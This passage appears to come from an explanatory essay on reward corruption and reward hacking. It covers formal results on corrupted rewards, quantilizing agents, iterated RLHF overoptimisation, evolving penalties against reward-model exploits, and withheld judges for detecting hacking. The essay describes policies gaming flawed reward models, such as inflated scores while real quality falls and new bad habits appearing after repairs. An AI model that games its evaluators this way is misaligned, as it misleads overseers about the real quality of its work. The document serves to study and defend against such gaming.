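In world 1, only the shower's reward is corrupt. In world 2, the shower's reward is correct and all the others are corrupt. A robot that maximizes observed reward stands in the shower, which is the worst choice in world 1 and the best in world 2. Going to the kitchen has the opposite result.

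Everitt and colleagues prove in a no-free-lunch theorem that this difficulty is general. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, as in the table. Each true reward r becomes 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it averages a true reward of g per minute in one, it averages 1 − g in the other. Let M and m be the highest and lowest averages that any policy could get in the first world. The highest average in the mirror world is then 1 − m, and the agent's two regrets are

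first world: M − g

mirror world: (1 − m) − (1 − g) = g − m

The regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in either world. The theorem follows from choosing the pair of worlds with the largest M − m. In the robot's two worlds, M − m is 0.9, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.45 in one of them.

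An agent therefore needs some assumption about which rewards can be corrupt. Given that at most one place has a corrupt reward, the robot can rule out world 2, where four do, but it still can't tell whether the corrupt reward is in the shower, in the kitchen or nowhere. Treating observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, as inverse reward design does, isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that does this can still have a regret of 0.99 per step in a process with 100 states that might be corrupt, even if at most two of them are. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best given the evidence, and in some possible world that state is corrupt.

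### Learning a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot that receives an inflated reward for standing in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

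Suppose that at most q states corrupt the observations that an agent makes in them, and that the agent can travel between any two states. It can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- it can observe that state's reward from a state known to be safe from corruption
- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q states

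A safe state always gives the right answer. If at most q observations of a state's reward are wrong, more than 2q observations are enough to find the true reward, because the correct ones form a majority. When q is 1, three observations are enough. For example, if a robot observes a reward of 1 for the shower while in the shower, but 0 from both the kitchen and the living room, the true reward is 0. With only two observations, one of 1 and one of 0, it couldn't decide. Learning may take a finite but very long time, because the bound in the proof grows exponentially with the distance between states.

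Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluation could meet the first condition if people assess situations while the robot is back in the laboratory. Stories about what people value could meet the second, because a robot can hear them in many places. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's actions mainly give information about nearby states, and the robot may misperceive those actions where its sensors are corrupt.

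These conditions closely match two of the replies to the regress. A safe state serves as a trusted authority, and a majority of more than 2q observations is a form of agreement. The theorem makes precise what an overseer has to assume, but the agent can't establish that assumption from its own observations. If any number of states may be corrupt, the impossibility result applies again, because all the observations could be wrong in a consistent way.

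The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward, not on which reward it observes. This is true of a short-circuited sensor but not of a human preference for flattery, which raises the score of a flattering answer wherever the grader reads it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgments probably call for different assumptions. Decoupled feedback is therefore a poor model of several judges who share a preference, though it is a good model of a second judge whom the policy cannot influence.

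### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still avoid relying on the highest one. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold, an idea Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would choose between the kitchen, the living room, the bedroom and the shower. In world 1, its expected true reward is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/4 = 0.6, compared with 0 for a robot that always picks the shower and 0.9 for one that knows the true rewards.

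If high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state it likes, a suitable threshold guarantees that

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q / number of states))²

The limit is about 0.06 when one state in 1,000 is corrupt, but it rises to 0.69 when one in five is corrupt and then guarantees very little.

Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning, a standard method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With a single good tile, the quantilizing agent's true reward fell to 0.05. It is unclear why this is so low, since choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one would give 0.45.

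The same idea applies to choosing among a language model's answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-n selection with n = 1,000 picks such an answer 63% of the time. A random choice from the top-scoring tenth picks one at most 1% of the time, because bad answers are 0.1% of all answers and the top tenth is 10%. However, the random choice usually gives a good answer rather than the best one.

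This protection wears off if developers train on the selected answers. The policy then produces bad answers up to 1% of the time. If the developers select the top tenth again, the share can reach 10%, and after a third round it can reach 100%.

### The corrected score as the next target

Any correction used in training faces a similar problem. A policy trained on scores that an overseer has corrected learns to produce what the overseer favors, including what the overseer favors by mistake. Wang and colleagues call this evaluator–policy co-adaptation. In their view, a better evaluator changes what the policy adapts to but may only redirect or hide the policy's exploitation of the evaluator.

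Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most direct test of repeated repair in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human graders. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the new reward model.

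In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original state each time. When training continued from an over-optimized policy instead, the damage was hard to undo. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimization after four.

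Part of the improvement came from having more data, since the fourth reward model could learn from four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also improved, so fresh examples helped too. The experiment is probably also optimistic because the new labels came from the gold model, which was correct by definition. Real graders might be misled by answers that a policy had learned to write for their approval.

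In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that a repaired evaluator can fail in new ways. They trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The score the reward model gave kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

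The researchers then tried to remove the reward model's known flaws. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a high-scoring reply with none of the known bad habits beat a reply with at least one, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000. The retrained reward model agreed with 78.61% of the test comparisons, almost the same as the original's 78.48%. As before, a policy trained on it earned more reward while its MindEval score eventually fell, and most of its bad habits were new.

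*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, offers an explanation that fits this result. It argues that the main fault of a fixed reward model is its lack of training examples in the regions that optimization creates, rather than inaccuracy. New examples cover the regions that the last policy reached, but the next policy goes somewhere else. In the paper's setting, a policy can leave the region its reward model was trained on within a few hundred updates, too fast for people to supply new labels.

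Corrections can do better if they continue throughout training. In Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent outputs every five training steps and may write a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. A second model checks every output, and

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Dynalize drops a penalty when the sampled outputs no longer trigger it. The counselling policy trained with it peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged these results, so the policy might only have learned to produce what that model scores highly. But a different judge, Kimi K3, gave Dynalize a larger final lead, 4.06 to 3.54.

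*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises even more of the reward. Every five steps, an AI agent examines recent outputs and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way of combining scores. The system tests each proposal on the same outputs and adopts it only if it corrects the fault without spoiling useful scores. Li and colleagues report less reward hacking than with fixed rewards, and the best writing and roleplay according to all three judges.

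The objection therefore holds for a single repair but overstates the problem for continuous correction. Continuous correction takes a lot of resources, though, and works only if the corrector detects each new fault. Dynalize can penalize a habit only after it has appeared in several outputs, and a fault will remain if its language model doesn't classify it as a fault.

### Checks kept out of training

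Baldo and colleagues noticed the decline only because MindEval played no part in training. This suggests another reply to the objection, which is to use some checks only for measurement. A policy can't learn to satisfy a judge whose verdicts never affect its rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses its hacking judge only during evaluation.

A withheld judge can help detect hacking even if it is biased. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge from a different model family grades the policy's outputs every 20 training steps, alongside the judge used in training. If the withheld judge always scores 5 points too low, its whole curve shifts down by 5 points, but that constant bias can't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. A gap between the two judges' scores that widens during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than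 a gap that was there from the start.

This argument applies only to constant biases. If the withheld judge marks down long answers, for example, its curve may fall as the answers get longer, even while they improve. Keeping a judge out of training prevents the policy from learning that judge's particular weaknesses, but doesn't remove weaknesses that the judge shares with the evaluator used in training.

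The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference between testing and training with two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks passers-by to translate a phrase will probably find one. Someone who puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 for saying "I want a million pounds" in French will not, because people who don't speak French will look the phrase up. Even a withheld test helps little, according to the post, if good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are good, and good ones are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

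Developers can also turn a withheld check into a target by retrying until a run passes. Suppose a bad training run has a 10% chance of passing. If the developers change something at random and try again after every failure, the chance that a bad run passes within ten attempts is 65%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar problem in calibrating a judge. Its developers tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

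Withholding every good check from training would be wasteful, because a policy can't learn from a check that never affects training. A reply to the forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues for using some checks in training and holding others in reserve. Training on Dynalize's penalties improved a benchmark score that wasn't used in training, which supports this approach. It seems sensible to train on automated checks that take little effort to run, which developers can replace when they stop being reliable, and to reserve careful human judgments for measurement. When a run fails a reserved check, developers should look for the cause, test the next run on fresh examples, and record how many runs failed before one passed.
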